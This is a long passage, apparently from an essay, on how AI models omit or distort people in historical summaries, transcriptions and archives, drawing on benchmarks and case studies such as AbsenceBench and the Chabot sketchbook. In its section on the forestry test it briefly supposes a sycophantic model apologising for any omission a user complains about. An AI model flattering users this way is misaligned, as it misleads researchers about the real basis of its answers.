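A document's position among the sources can also affect how much of it is lost. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. A separate model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and software scored how closely the reconstruction matched the original speech. The score was low if the summary had left out a speaker or credited their argument to someone else.

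The table gives the scores that the fitted equations predict for someone who speaks at the start, halfway through or at the end. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, which no short summary could achieve.

| Model and method | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, all at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 3 (a small model), all at once | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
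| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

GPT-5 was the least affected by speaking order. Gemma 3 left out many of the middle speakers. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this bias in any of them.

Working in stages did help. The model first summarised each speech separately, under headings such as the speaker's position and arguments. It then combined the material under each heading and wrote the final summary from that. For Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the predicted score of a speaker in the middle from 0.17 to 0.26, but the opening speaker's fell from 0.46 to 0.38. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) also got better coverage of its sources by extracting key points from each document and choosing a varied set before writing. Such methods ensure that the model reads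 every document, but a detail within one can now be lost in any of several rounds of shortening instead of just one.

Two other biases remained. Most of the models covered left-of-centre parties more fully, mainly by including more of what their members said rather than by misrepresenting their opponents. Speakers of less widely used languages also scored lower, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues note that those translations may already have lost something, because the Parliament often translated through a third language. Their scoring software may also have handled the smaller languages less well.

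Position had a weaker effect, or none, in other tests. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries resembled the beginning of a text only slightly more than the middle, with average similarity ranging from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and from 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle. In the test with 1,000 opinions, order had no meaningful effect. Order may have mattered less there than in the debates because a summary of short, anonymous opinions doesn't have to keep track of who said what.

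The order in which a model receives documents can affect its summary, and this would matter most in an archive where the order followed rank. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers sorted tweets by dialect and found that the summaries could favour whichever group came first. A colonial file might open with a governor's letter, continue with villagers' complaints and close with the governor's decision. A model that neglected the middle of the file would neglect the villagers, even if its training had not taught it to favour governors.

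### Prisoners with happy endings

Models can also change a person's story by giving it a plot. When Sanjurjo's team asked models to draft biographies of the people in the Havana registers, the drafts tended to follow a hero's path from adversity through striving to redemption. The team tried to prevent this through its instructions, but every attempt failed. The registers rarely record redemption, and instead describe prisoners who reoffended, moved between jurisdictions, caught fever, or were released without comment.

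Models reuse plots in fiction as well. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini's stories for many countries had much the same plot, often ending with a village that becomes a beacon of hope.

Todd Presner's laboratory at UCLA also found "beacon of hope" among the stock phrases in AI-written accounts of the Holocaust. The laboratory's chapter in *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory*, by Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2026), describes an "optimism bias" that turns atrocities into stories of resilience with a tidy moral. The chapter illustrates this with typical phrases but gives no counts, and models generated many of the accounts without being given any testimony. The Havana drafts are more surprising because the models had been asked to use the records of the people they were writing about.

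One possible cause is survivorship bias in the biographies that models learn from. Publishers rarely commission a biography of someone who went to prison twice and died there of fever, so most biographies of people who suffered are about those who overcame it. Raters who prefer uplifting answers could strengthen the tendency. Nobody has tested either explanation on the Havana drafts, and Sanjurjo doesn't report how many drafts there were.

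Human historians impose plots too. Haitian historians passed over the killing of Sans Souci because it spoiled a national epic. But they were writing about one revolution, while a model can apply the same plot to thousands of prisoners in an afternoon. The plot also affects which facts are included. A second offence or a death in custody spoils a story of redemption, and the Havana model tends to miss both in transcription. Even if it transcribes them, a biographer who wants a happy ending has a reason to leave them out.

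## Can a model notice what is missing?

The Havana team can catch a missing death note because it compares two independent readings of each page. If a model could notice gaps by itself, it could warn historians about omissions in a transcription or summary, and perhaps about what the archive itself leaves out. How hard this is depends on what the model can compare. It may have both the complete original and a shortened copy. It may have only part of a series, such as a parish's yearly registers, along with the number of volumes there should be. Or there may be no record of the missing people, as with the black women absent from the Barbados court case that Marisa Fuentes studied.

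### Spotting a deleted line

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested 14 models with the original at hand. They took poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code, deleted about 10% of the lines, and asked each model to list what was missing. The test had 4,302 items. With both versions included, an item averaged about 5,000 tokens, well within what the models could read at once. The researchers scored the answers with a measure called F1:

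F1 = 2PC / (P + C)

P is the share of the lines a model listed that were actually missing, and C is the share of the missing lines that it listed. F1 is high only when both are high. If ten lines are missing from a 100-line poem, a model that lists all 100 lines has a C of 1 but a P of only 0.1, so its F1 is 18%.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned on, had the best average score, 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on code. A simple program that compared the two versions line by line could have solved the whole test.

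Models were much better at finding additions than deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the poems, three models scored close to 99.5%. The same three scored between 30.2% and 73.5% on deleted lines. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem even without the original to compare, while a poem that has lost a line may still read well.

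Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they would struggle to notice a single death dropped from the transcription of a prison register.

### Why gaps might be hard to see

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the calculation a model uses to decide which parts of a text matter for the next word. Each piece of the text has a list of numbers called its key. The model compares each key, k, with another list, q, which represents roughly what it needs at that point. Leaving out a scaling factor, piece i gets the weight:

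exp(q · kᵢ) / Σ exp(q · kⱼ)

Attention weights always add up to 1 across the pieces of text that are present, so none of the weight can go to a gap. An inserted line has its own keys, but a deleted line has keys only in the original, so the model has to detect that nothing in the copy matches it.

To test this idea, Fu and colleagues marked each deletion with either the words "missing line" or a row of ten underscores. Across both markers and three models, scores rose by an average of about 16 percentage points, a relative gain of 35.7%. With the "missing line" marker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%.

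The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't rule out others, because a marker also shows how many lines are missing and where. That information would help a person too, and it would help a model whatever the reason for its difficulty.

### Have newer models overcome the problem?

The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed 71.2% as the top score in June 2026, but at least one later model has done much better. For *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about making AI experiments repeatable, researchers had a coding agent rebuild the test and run it on Claude 4 Sonnet with two versions of the prompt. Claude scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, without any markers. If Claude still relies on attention, as most researchers assume, attention doesn't prevent a model from finding deleted lines.

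Claude still had difficulty with code, scoring 23.4% with one prompt and 44.7% with the other. It found at least 92.6% of the missing lines but also listed many that were not missing. With the worse prompt, it listed an average of 26 lines per item when fewer than four were missing.

The scores also depended on how the researchers organised the work. In the first full run, the overall score was 59% with one prompt and 71% with the other, because Claude failed to follow the instructions when the input was long. The scores rose to 92% and 96% after the researchers split the job into smaller batches, checked them and reran some. A historian who gives a model a thick file all at once may get results closer to those of the first run.

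Damaged text can also make deletions harder for a model to notice. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) imitated text-recognition errors by inserting spaces inside words in contracts, code and maths problems. Such errors would turn "parish register" into "par ish reg ister". On the contracts and maths problems, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku became worse at finding deleted lines as the damage increased to a moderate level. The models' performance partly recovered when a space separated nearly every letter.

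Tong and colleagues suspect that models process normal text as words and completely broken text as letters, and that neither method works well on a mixture. Worked examples in the prompt did not solve the problem for Gemini. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 but often did not help Gemini. Scanned documents typically have moderate damage, so models may be most likely to miss a lost line in the cheap newspapers whose scans contain the most errors.

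Nobody appears to have published AbsenceBench scores for GPT-6 or the Claude 5 models. The weakness has probably gone for clean prose or verse when the model also has the original. A historian with two clean texts should still use an ordinary file-comparison program, which will find every deleted line with almost no effort.

### Facts missing from a summary

Comparing a summary with the original line by line doesn't work, because almost every line differs. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where AI scribes draft clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. In three audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in these notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second model, called a judge, could find the omissions by reading the transcript and the note.

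The test used 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single error. In 298 pairs the flawed note left out a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained something added or altered. A judge's accuracy was how often it gave the flawed note the lower score, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. Across eight simple judge designs, accuracy was 79% to 94% on added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% on omissions.

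Telling a judge to look for omissions helped a little. One judge flagged 25.6% of the notes that had an omission when it was explicitly told to report omissions, and 13.1% when it wasn't. It wrongly flagged 12.1% of the complete notes in both cases.

A bigger change to the task worked better. Fox and colleagues had the model list the facts established in the transcript and then check the note for each one, so it answered questions about particular facts instead of the open question "is anything missing?" The more sensitive of two methods that did this flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. Both methods failed when the missing fact was mentioned in passing elsewhere in the note.

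A note that passes such a check may still be incomplete. Suppose that 30% of a historian's summaries lack an important fact and that the medical rates apply here too. Out of 1,000 summaries, the check would flag 111 of the 300 with an omission and 43 of the 700 without one. Of the 846 that passed, 189 would still have an omission, or 22%, compared with 30% before the check.

The eight simple judges answered without reasoning first, which may have lowered their scores. One prompt that told the model to list the facts first scored 55% on omissions without reasoning and 67% with it. Human reviewers may not share the models' particular weakness with omissions. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, which used a different task, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

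### When does an empty search mean "no"?

Without an original, a model can only compare a record with what it ought to contain. This is manageable when a simple rule defines the full series. An archivist who knows that a parish filled one register a year from 1800 to 1850 can see that the volume for 1831 is missing, and a model can check the same list of years.

Models are poor at finding omissions in lists. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer keys with planted mistakes. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. They were also worse at writing out a complete set than at judging whether a given item belonged to it. With time to reason, GPT-5.1 did almost equally well at both tasks when a short rule defined the set, such as all the words in a list that contain a double letter. A short rule can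 define a complete run of yearly registers, but not "everyone who suffered under this policy".

Even when a model detects that something is missing from a record, it has to infer what the absence means. Suppose a historian asks whether any church in a town baptised a child called Ann Pierce in 1831, and the record supplied doesn't list her. The answer is no if the record is a complete and accurate list of the town's baptisms. It is unknown if the record is only a selection of entries, or if it is complete but covers only the Anglican church, since the family may have been Catholic.

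Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, turn this into two conditions. The record must be complete for the scope it claims, S(E), and that scope must contain the scope of the question, S(q):

S(q) ⊆ S(E)

One study tested models on 2,500 pairs of examples in which the question and the listed facts stayed the same and only the description of the record's coverage changed. The right answer was "no" if the record was complete and "unknown" if it was partial. Models from three families often treated partial records as complete, especially when the description only implied that something might be missing. They made the same mistake with real conference proceedings and drug labels. Prompt changes that reduced one kind of mistake tended to increase the other, so models either answered "no" too readily or answered "unknown" when the record was complete.

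Few archives are as complete as a conference index. An archive assistant makes the mistake easier to make, because the model receives a few passages and may have no information about how much of the archive the search covered.

Models may also fill a gap instead of reporting it. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), two small models answered questions that the supplied material covered only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%. However, the questions already named the missing parts, and the instruction gives a model no reason to mention something that neither the question nor the material brings up.

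### Knowledge that a model doesn't volunteer

All five models in Lorna Waddington's forestry test left Indigenous practice out of their first answers, even though she had chosen forest management because it is an uncontroversial topic. The models could describe the practice when challenged.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which models given a particular task omit safety-critical signals they can otherwise report. It attributes these omissions to the way a task limits what a model reports. If the same thing happened in the forestry test, more training data on Indigenous practice might not have changed the answers much.

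However, any short answer about forestry leaves out most of the world's practices, and Waddington doesn't report whether the models also omitted others, such as medieval European coppicing or Japanese village woodlands. If they did, the omission may reflect a preference for modern professional forestry rather than neglect of Indigenous people in particular. Even a model that mentioned Indigenous practice 45% of the time would omit it from every one of five independent answers about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

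The models' explanations are also weak evidence. After a second challenge, one model's explanation was that it had "defaulted to a conventional Western forestry framework". Waddington finds this telling, but she also warns that a model's account of its own failure is no more reliable than its other answers. A sycophantic model might apologise for any omission a user complained about. A researcher could test this by complaining that the answer left out something irrelevant, such as Byzantine tax law, and seeing whether the model apologised for that too.

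Waddington calls the forestry omission "structural absence", one of four types of failure she has proposed after documenting sessions with seven systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. "Governed suppression" covers refusals, such as the one over the Hossbach Memorandum. "Representational distortion" means a model has the material but gets it wrong. For example, one system described the figures on an antisemitic German election poster as idealised "Aryans", when they were caricatures of Jewish politicians. "Epistemic instability" covers confident answers with no stable basis, such as the one that credited a passage from *Mein Kampf* to Liddell Hart.

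Some of these failures are easier for a user to notice than others. A refusal is obvious, even if the reason for it isn't. Someone who can see the poster can correct the description, though Waddington points out that a visually impaired researcher could not. Nothing in the forestry answers would alert a user to the failure.

Waddington argues that these failures are not "bugs awaiting a patch", because they recur across systems from different companies. This suggests a common cause, but developers may still be able to fix it. In 2025, all 14 models in AbsenceBench had trouble finding deleted lines, but a later model found nearly all of them in poems and number sequences.

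### How historians infer a silence

In the forestry test, the models only had to mention what they had learned. Historians face a harder problem when nobody recorded something, because they then have to reason from what they would expect to find.

The lack of a record counts against an event only if the event would probably have left one. Let p be the probability that a historian gives to an event before searching, and r the probability that the search would find a record if the event had happened. If the search finds nothing, the probability of the event becomes:

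p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Suppose the historian starts out thinking an event is 50% likely to have happened. A royal visit to a town would almost certainly have left records, so r, the chance of finding a record if the event happened, might be 0.9, and an empty search lowers the probability to 9%. An overseer's beating of an enslaved worker would rarely have left any, so r might be 0.05, and an empty search lowers the probability only to 49%. To judge how much an empty search counts as evidence, the historian has to know who kept the records and what they bothered to write down.

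An unexpected gap in a record can also be evidence that something was left out or lost. If a plantation's books list forty women of childbearing age but only two births in several years, a historian who knows the usual birth rates may suspect that the overseer left out babies who died. If a letter answers one that isn't in the file, the missing letter must once have existed. Marisa Fuentes's reading of the Barbados court case began with a gap of this kind.

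Reading against the grain uses similar reasoning. A law that forbids enslaved people from gathering at night suggests that they were gathering, or at least that officials feared they were, even if nobody who attended left an account. The historian still has to decide between the two explanations, usually by using other sources.

### Can a prompt supply the expectation?

A historian could ask a model to list the groups who lived in a colonial town, then check which of them appear in a court file and explain why any missing group might matter. This resembles the change that helped the clinical judges, except that the list would come from the model's general knowledge instead of a transcript. That knowledge is often enough for a useful start. Fable, for example, pointed Jim Clifford to the biographies he had overlooked.

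But the list would have the same gaps as the training data. A model could draw on decades of scholarship about enslaved women in a well-studied Caribbean port. For a district known only through its officials' reports, it would probably list the groups the officials named. The historian could correct the list only with knowledge from other sources.

A model may also report omissions where there are none. Asked who is missing, it will nearly always name someone, but a group may be absent from a file simply because the dispute had nothing to do with them. Nobody appears to have measured how well models can tell this kind of absence from a real omission in historical records. A researcher could take the court files of a well-documented town, remove every trace of one group from half of them, and ask a model who is missing from each file. If the model named that group as often for the untouched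 files as for the altered ones, it would be repeating a list of commonly neglected people regardless of the evidence. The researcher would have to know about a group to remove it, so the test could not cover people who left no trace in any source.

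## Can AI recover what the record has hidden?

Many people whom historians have overlooked left traces in unindexed documents or in scraps of evidence scattered across several archives. AI has begun to find these people, but it cannot recover anyone who left no trace in any source.

### People missing from an index

Some time after 1773, Thiberius Domingo, a bookkeeper for the Dutch East India Company, dictated his will to a notary from his sickbed. He freed two enslaved people, Poedak and Bermoela, on condition that they join the Reformed Church. He left his estate to an adopted son, aged eleven months. If the boy died under age or unmarried, a third would go to the boy's mother, Poedak. Luthra and colleagues print this passage with an English translation that gives the share to Poedak's mother, but the Dutch text gives it to Poedak herself.

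The nineteenth-century index to the wills leaves Poedak out, so Luthra and colleagues set out to train a program that would find everyone. Ordinary name-finding software would miss many enslaved people, because a notary might write only "the male slave". The team's six annotators therefore marked such phrases as mentions of people too. They worked through 2,193 pages, about 4% of the archive, and noted each person's gender, legal status and role in the will. They made 68,429 annotations, including 11,715 mentions of people.

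The annotators recorded gender or legal status only where the text made it clear. They did not tag ethnic origin, because a wrong guess would attach a new label to someone colonial officials had already labelled. But "free" in these wills could describe a person released from slavery, that person's child, or a local person who had never been enslaved, and the annotators had to use one label for all three.

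On pages it had not seen, the team's neural network found 57% of the people, places and organisations that the annotators had marked, and 71% of the items it picked out were right. These figures count an overlap of at least one word as a success. When the network had to mark exactly the right words, they fell to 41% and 51% respectively. The task is hard for people too, and the annotators agreed only moderately about where a mention began and ended.

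For people like Poedak, even 57% is a large improvement on an index that omits them entirely. The false finds do little harm, because a researcher can open the page and discard them. But an index built this way would still favour people whom the notary mentioned often. If the program finds each mention with a probability of 0.57, and its misses are independent, someone with k mentions has this chance of appearing in the index:

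1 − 0.43ᵏ

That is 57% for a person mentioned once and 92% for a person mentioned three times. The published scores don't separate enslaved people from free people, so it is unclear whether the program missed enslaved people more often. The program dates from 2022, and a current model would probably do better.

Luthra and colleagues warn that descendants who search colonial records for an ancestor's voice often end up disappointed and angry. A better index would help them find Poedak's name, but the page would still list her as property.

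### Millions of unread pages

Indexing handwritten pages depends on transcription, which has improved quickly. Transkribus, a widely used handwriting-recognition service, misread roughly 5 to 7% of characters in the Dutch wills. Prokop (2026) says in *Introducing Text Titan II* that the service's newest general model, trained on more than 250 million words, makes about 47% fewer character errors on average than the previous one.

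The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that AI is helping to read 10 million Hebrew pages, 14,600 Latin pages from Notre Dame, and the fragile scrolls of Herculaneum. A scholar who read 50 of the Hebrew pages every day would need almost 550 years to finish. AI has also made some texts readable that people could see but not understand. Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve a coded Napoleonic message from 1809 in six hours.

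Transcription can lose lines, but the arithmetic in some records can expose the errors. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) describes having that model use a merchant firm's own sums to correct an 8,002-row transcription of its daybook against 353 page images. If the transcription says that three pounds of sugar at 1s 2d a pound come to 3s 8d, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because the total should be 3s 6d. The check can also expose a missing item, because the remaining items won't add up to the subtotal. The job took a few hours, and two earlier models had done it less thoroughly. This method can't detect a death missing from a prison register, because the register has no totals that would reveal it.

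Once the pages are searchable, historians can ask questions nobody could have answered by hand. Ben Vinson III, a historian of colonial Latin America, writes in Perspectives on History (2026) about the Spanish words *somos* ("we are") and *soy* ("I am"). In the 1790s, black militiamen in Puebla, Mexico, asked the king not to put white officers in their units and wrote that "although somos pardo in color, we are noble". Vinson thinks such phrases may sometimes show people claiming a black identity in archives that mostly record what officials and landowners wanted.

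Vinson expects that colonial archives contain millions of uses of *somos*. A model could sort them by region, period, class and gender, and follow individuals from one file to another, but he has only begun to build it. Even with more pages, he cautions, a scribe may have chosen the word, and a machine may miss "the subtle sounds of subaltern voices" that a person would catch.

### Joining scattered evidence

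Other people are hard to find because each archive holds only a fragment about them. *How the Smithsonian is using AI to connect artifacts from the American Revolution* (Sloan, 2026) reports that Smithsonian researchers have used AI to search several catalogues together. They found a silversmith who, around 1774, was running newspaper advertisements for a cream jug similar to one in the Smithsonian's collection.

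Jacob Polay tried to make such connections systematically. In Active History's *Can You Read Two Million Pages?* (2026), he explains why ordinary retrieval often fails at this. When he asked a standard system about sugar exports, it returned five descriptions of sugar cane from a single book of poetry. It missed the customs ledgers, which had the answer, because they were less similar to the question.

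Polay converted 20,000 early modern documents into a knowledge graph of 218,000 people, places and things, joined by 692,000 links that each record a fact, such as "sugar – exported to – London". He then gave thirty historical questions to eight systems. Plain retrieval scored 48.4%, the best ready-made system 61.6%, and a system he designed himself 71.2%. His system split each question into parts, took notes on every source separately, and flagged contradictions instead of averaging them out. When asked how exports of Caribbean ginger had changed over sixty years, it gave a decade-by-decade answer that no single page contained. Polay both designed the winning system and graded the answers, so someone else should repeat the comparison.

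A graph can link "Barbadoes" and "Barbados" as the same island, but if a slaveholder renamed a woman and no surviving document gives both names, it can't connect the records from before and after the change. Luthra and colleagues call renaming a kind of "archival death" because historians can no longer tell where the person came from.

### The anonymous sketchbook

The best-known recovery so far began in 2022, when Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, came across a book of drawings in Yale's library catalogue. An unknown traveller had filled it in 1808 on a journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and back. It has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings, and shows several places that were destroyed a few years later. Only three drawings are dated, and the only writing is short captions in a distinctive hand. Humphries had spent many hours trying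 to identify the artist.

In autumn 2026 he gave the problem to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, expecting it to fail. The model named an artist in 22 minutes. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes how the model reached this answer. The diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, mentions that the Viscount of Chabot left for the interior on 6 June 1808. Chabot was a Frenchman who had served in the British army. The sketchbook has a drawing of the Chaudière Falls, in present-day Ottawa, dated 8 June.

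Thousands of people travelled that route in the early nineteenth century, so matching dates were not proof. But the model found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis by Juliette Reboul that mentioned a diary of Chabot's journey. The diary was on microfilm, with copies at Cleveland State University. The model predicted that the diary would settle the question, and Humphries ordered reproductions. The handwriting matched the captions in the sketchbook. On 18 June, Chabot reached Fort St Joseph, on Lake Huron, wrote "I made a sketch", and described the same view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook.

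This is much better evidence of ability than a fluent argument for Chabot would have been. The model named him before Humphries had seen the diary, which would almost certainly have exposed a wrong answer. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but missed the diary, which would have left Humphries with only a plausible guess. The diary is also valuable in itself, with about 162 pages on life in Canada and the fur trade. Here AI led a historian to a record outside the digital collections, although the usual worry is that it will keep historians away from such records.

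This is still only one success, and Humphries doesn't give a success rate for similar mysteries. Chabot was also fairly easy to trace, for someone so obscure. He was a nobleman who kept a diary, and another diarist noted his departure. Most of the voyageurs, the hired men who paddled the canoes, could not write. If one of them had made the drawings, the model would have had far less evidence to work with.

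The choice of problems may therefore decide who gets recovered. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, argues that teams of historians working with current models would make many advances. He suggests starting with problems that experts have already identified, whose sources are fully digitised, and whose solutions people can clearly prove or disprove. These rules are sensible for getting results, but they also steer the work towards people whom archivists and historians have already noticed.

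### An answer that was not online

Humphries thought it unlikely that a person could have replicated what the model did. After he published his account, Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park, told him that he and his colleague Shawn Patterson had already identified Chabot two years earlier, while preparing an in-person exhibition (Humphries, 2026, *The Implications of Fast History*). Zettek later found the diary too. They had not put any of this online.

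Humphries had unknowingly helped start their investigation. In January 2023 he sent a copy of the fort drawing to Parks Canada, which runs the Fort St Joseph site, and the picture reached people who were curious about it. Their research followed much the same path as the model's.

Zettek and Patterson's work makes the model's achievement more credible in one respect, because the two investigations agreed without one copying the other. The problem was also evidently one that professional historians work on. Their search ran from 2023 to about 2024, while the model needed less than half an hour. Humphries calls this "fast history" and doubts that human historians can keep up with it.

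The story also shows how much knowledge is unavailable to a model. Humphries had chosen the sketchbook because he believed, correctly, that nobody had posted a solution online, but staff at a museum in Ontario had already found one. Radar Digital described the question as a mystery that had gone unsolved for more than two centuries. If Zettek had not seen the post and written to its author, the published record would have credited the discovery to a model and omitted the two people who made it first.

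Museum staff, local historians and families hold much knowledge of this kind, and some communities pass on their history by word of mouth. If AI produces discoveries faster than these people can hear about them and reply, it could leave out what they know each time it recovers something the archives omitted. Humphries wrote the second post partly to give Zettek and Patterson credit. This was easy because they had noticed the claim within days and he took them seriously.

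### Stories about people nobody described

Better searching cannot recover events that no one recorded. In 2008 Saidiya Hartman, an American scholar of slavery, proposed a method she called critical fabulation. The writer gathers what survives about a person the archive barely mentions and tells a story about what might have happened, often from that person's point of view. The story has to fit the evidence, and the writer must not pass it off as fact. Hartman's central figure, "Venus", stands for the enslaved women of the Atlantic world. Hartman wanted to describe "the conditions that determine the appearance of Venus and that dictate her silence".

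*Critical Confabulation* tests whether language models could help recover what the record has hidden. Psychologists use the word "confabulation" for filling a gap in memory with a coherent story, and models do something similar when they make things up. The researchers hoped to make this fault useful by keeping the inventions close to the evidence.

The researchers needed gaps whose true contents they knew but the models hadn't been trained on. They began with 20,686 documents of black writing and thought, from the early 1700s to modern times, many of them hard to find in print. One family of models, OLMo-2, has public training data, so they searched it and discarded the 21% of documents that appeared to be in it. They also removed folktales and stories. From the rest they chose 156 "hidden figures", people who appeared in at least three documents but were rare or absent in OLMo-2's training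 data.

Another model turned the documents about each person into a timeline, typically of six events, with one sentence for each. The researchers then hid one event and asked the models to reconstruct it from the others. In an invented example, a timeline might say that a woman opened a school in 1868 and sued the town in 1871, with the event of 1870 missing. The models also received the date range of the hidden event and, in half the tests, its type. A program counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the real event met a threshold based on a history student's judgements.

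GPT-5-chat did best, scoring 59.7% in its most successful test. Most models scored below 50%. On average, the models reconstructed 44.8% of events about a person's position or occupation, but 24.9% of those about thoughts and opinions. Telling them what type of event was missing usually raised their scores by 2 to 10 percentage points. Some prompts that encouraged invention also helped, but others made the results much worse.

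These scores are impressive for guesses about obscure people, but they are low for a biography. If a writer used the best model to fill three gaps in one life, and each guess independently had a 59.7% chance of being right, all three would be right only 21% of the time. In a real archive, nobody has the hidden sentence to check against, so a reader couldn't tell the right guesses from the wrong ones.

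### Do such stories restore people or replace them?

One argument for controlled invention is that a historian who writes only what a slave trader's papers support will mostly repeat what the trader chose to write down. *Critical Confabulation* adds a practical argument. Fitting a story to thousands of scattered fragments of evidence takes a scholar a long time, so few of the people in the records ever have their story told. A model could propose several stories for each gap, all consistent with the evidence, for scholars to examine.

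The experiment supports this only in part, because its gaps differ from the ones Hartman wrote about. The hidden events had all been recorded, and all came from the lives of people with at least three surviving documents. Events that nobody recorded are probably different in kind. A model that learned to fill gaps in plantation accounts from the surviving entries would suggest more sales and harvests, but rarely a baby who died before the overseer wrote down the birth.

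Models also tend to invent what is typical. A journalist whose article appears on the history site Bunk asked GPT-4 to write an entry in an eighteenth-century fur trader's diary. It produced drizzle "cloaking the forest in a veil of mist and melancholy". Real traders' diaries sound nothing like this. Newer models write better imitations, which are more dangerous because a reader would be less likely to notice them. In the masked-event test, the models often failed on the same events. At least ten models failed on each of 59.1% of the events. Asking several models for alternatives may therefore produce variations on one wrong idea.

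The low scores on thoughts and opinions are a serious problem for this use in particular, because critical fabulation tries to recover what a person saw and felt, while archives best record offices and occupations. Hartman's own words also suggest a more restrained aim than filling gaps. An account of the conditions that kept Venus silent can be accurate without inventing any thoughts for her. A paragraph of invented thoughts hides that silence unless a label saying who invented them, and why, stays attached whenever the paragraph is reused. *Critical Confabulation* leaves tracking provenance to future work.

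A guess is most useful when it helps a historian decide where to look. Domingo adopted the infant son of a woman he enslaved, freed her, and named her as a possible heir. A model might generate the guess that Domingo was the boy's father. That could be wrong, but it is a reason to look for a baptism record or a deed of manumission. The Indonesian National Archives hold about 1,160 metres of papers from Batavia's notaries, and one of them might contain the answer, as a microfilm in Cleveland did for Chabot. If the model instead described how Poedak felt when she heard the will, no document would be likely to confirm or refute it, and a historian would have little reason to prefer that description to any other the model could write.

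### Models that stop in 1913

Hindsight can hide parts of the past too. Anyone writing about 1913 knows that a world war began the next year, and may pass over whatever did not lead to it. This happens at the last of Trouillot's moments, when people decide in retrospect what mattered. An ordinary language model is trained on a century of writing shaped by such decisions.

*A Language Model from 1913* tries to keep modern ideas out of a model by training it only on English texts from 1700 to 1913. The researchers stripped out library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions. Training the model to answer questions could have brought modern ideas back, because sample answers normally come from living people or current models. The researchers therefore limited their sample answers to words from an old source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

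To test whether the cut-off worked, they measured how much descriptions of historical events surprised the model:

−log₂ p(description) / length of the description in bytes

Here p is the probability the model gives the whole description, and a byte is usually one letter, space or punctuation mark. A higher score means greater surprise. The 1913 model's scores began to rise around its cut-off, while the scores of Llama 3.1, an ordinary model, stayed fairly flat.

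Some later knowledge still got in. The model could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to library volumes catalogued under the year their series began, though the volumes came out much later. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, could also name the American president of 1936.

These models are poor reference works. When asked about events before its cut-off, the best version of the 1913 model gave the right year and some correct information for only 6.2% of them. Talkie did so for 34.5%. The models are more promising as a way to study how people wrote and what they took for granted. Rewriting multiple-choice questions about everyday activities in older prose raised the 1913 model's score from 36.2% to 40.0% and lowered that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66.2% to 54.0%.

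A cut-off date removes what later people wrote, but not their influence on which older books survived and which ones libraries scanned. It also doesn't change who had access to print. The training text includes the words of poor defendants and witnesses, as taken down by a shorthand writer, in trials from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, but these trials make up only 0.07% of the total. The Harvard books that dominate the training text lean towards American publishers, and no separate collection comes from India, Africa or the Caribbean. If asked what people in 1913 thought of the British Empire, the model will answer mainly like the people who published books about it.

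Ending a model's training text in 1913 removes hindsight, but it also removes a century of historians' work recovering people the record had hidden. Such a model has learned nothing from Trouillot's 1995 account of Sans Souci or Marjoleine Kars's 2020 history of the Berbice revolt. A historian could put the same question to the 1913 model and a current one, and look at which people appear only in the current model's answer. Some of them will be there because later historians went back to the archives to find them.

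## How can an AI-written history be checked for what it leaves out?

Checking an account's references exposes fabrications but not omissions, because a person the account leaves out has no footnote to check. A reader could confirm every reference in a history of the French campaign in Saint-Domingue without learning that Sans Souci existed.

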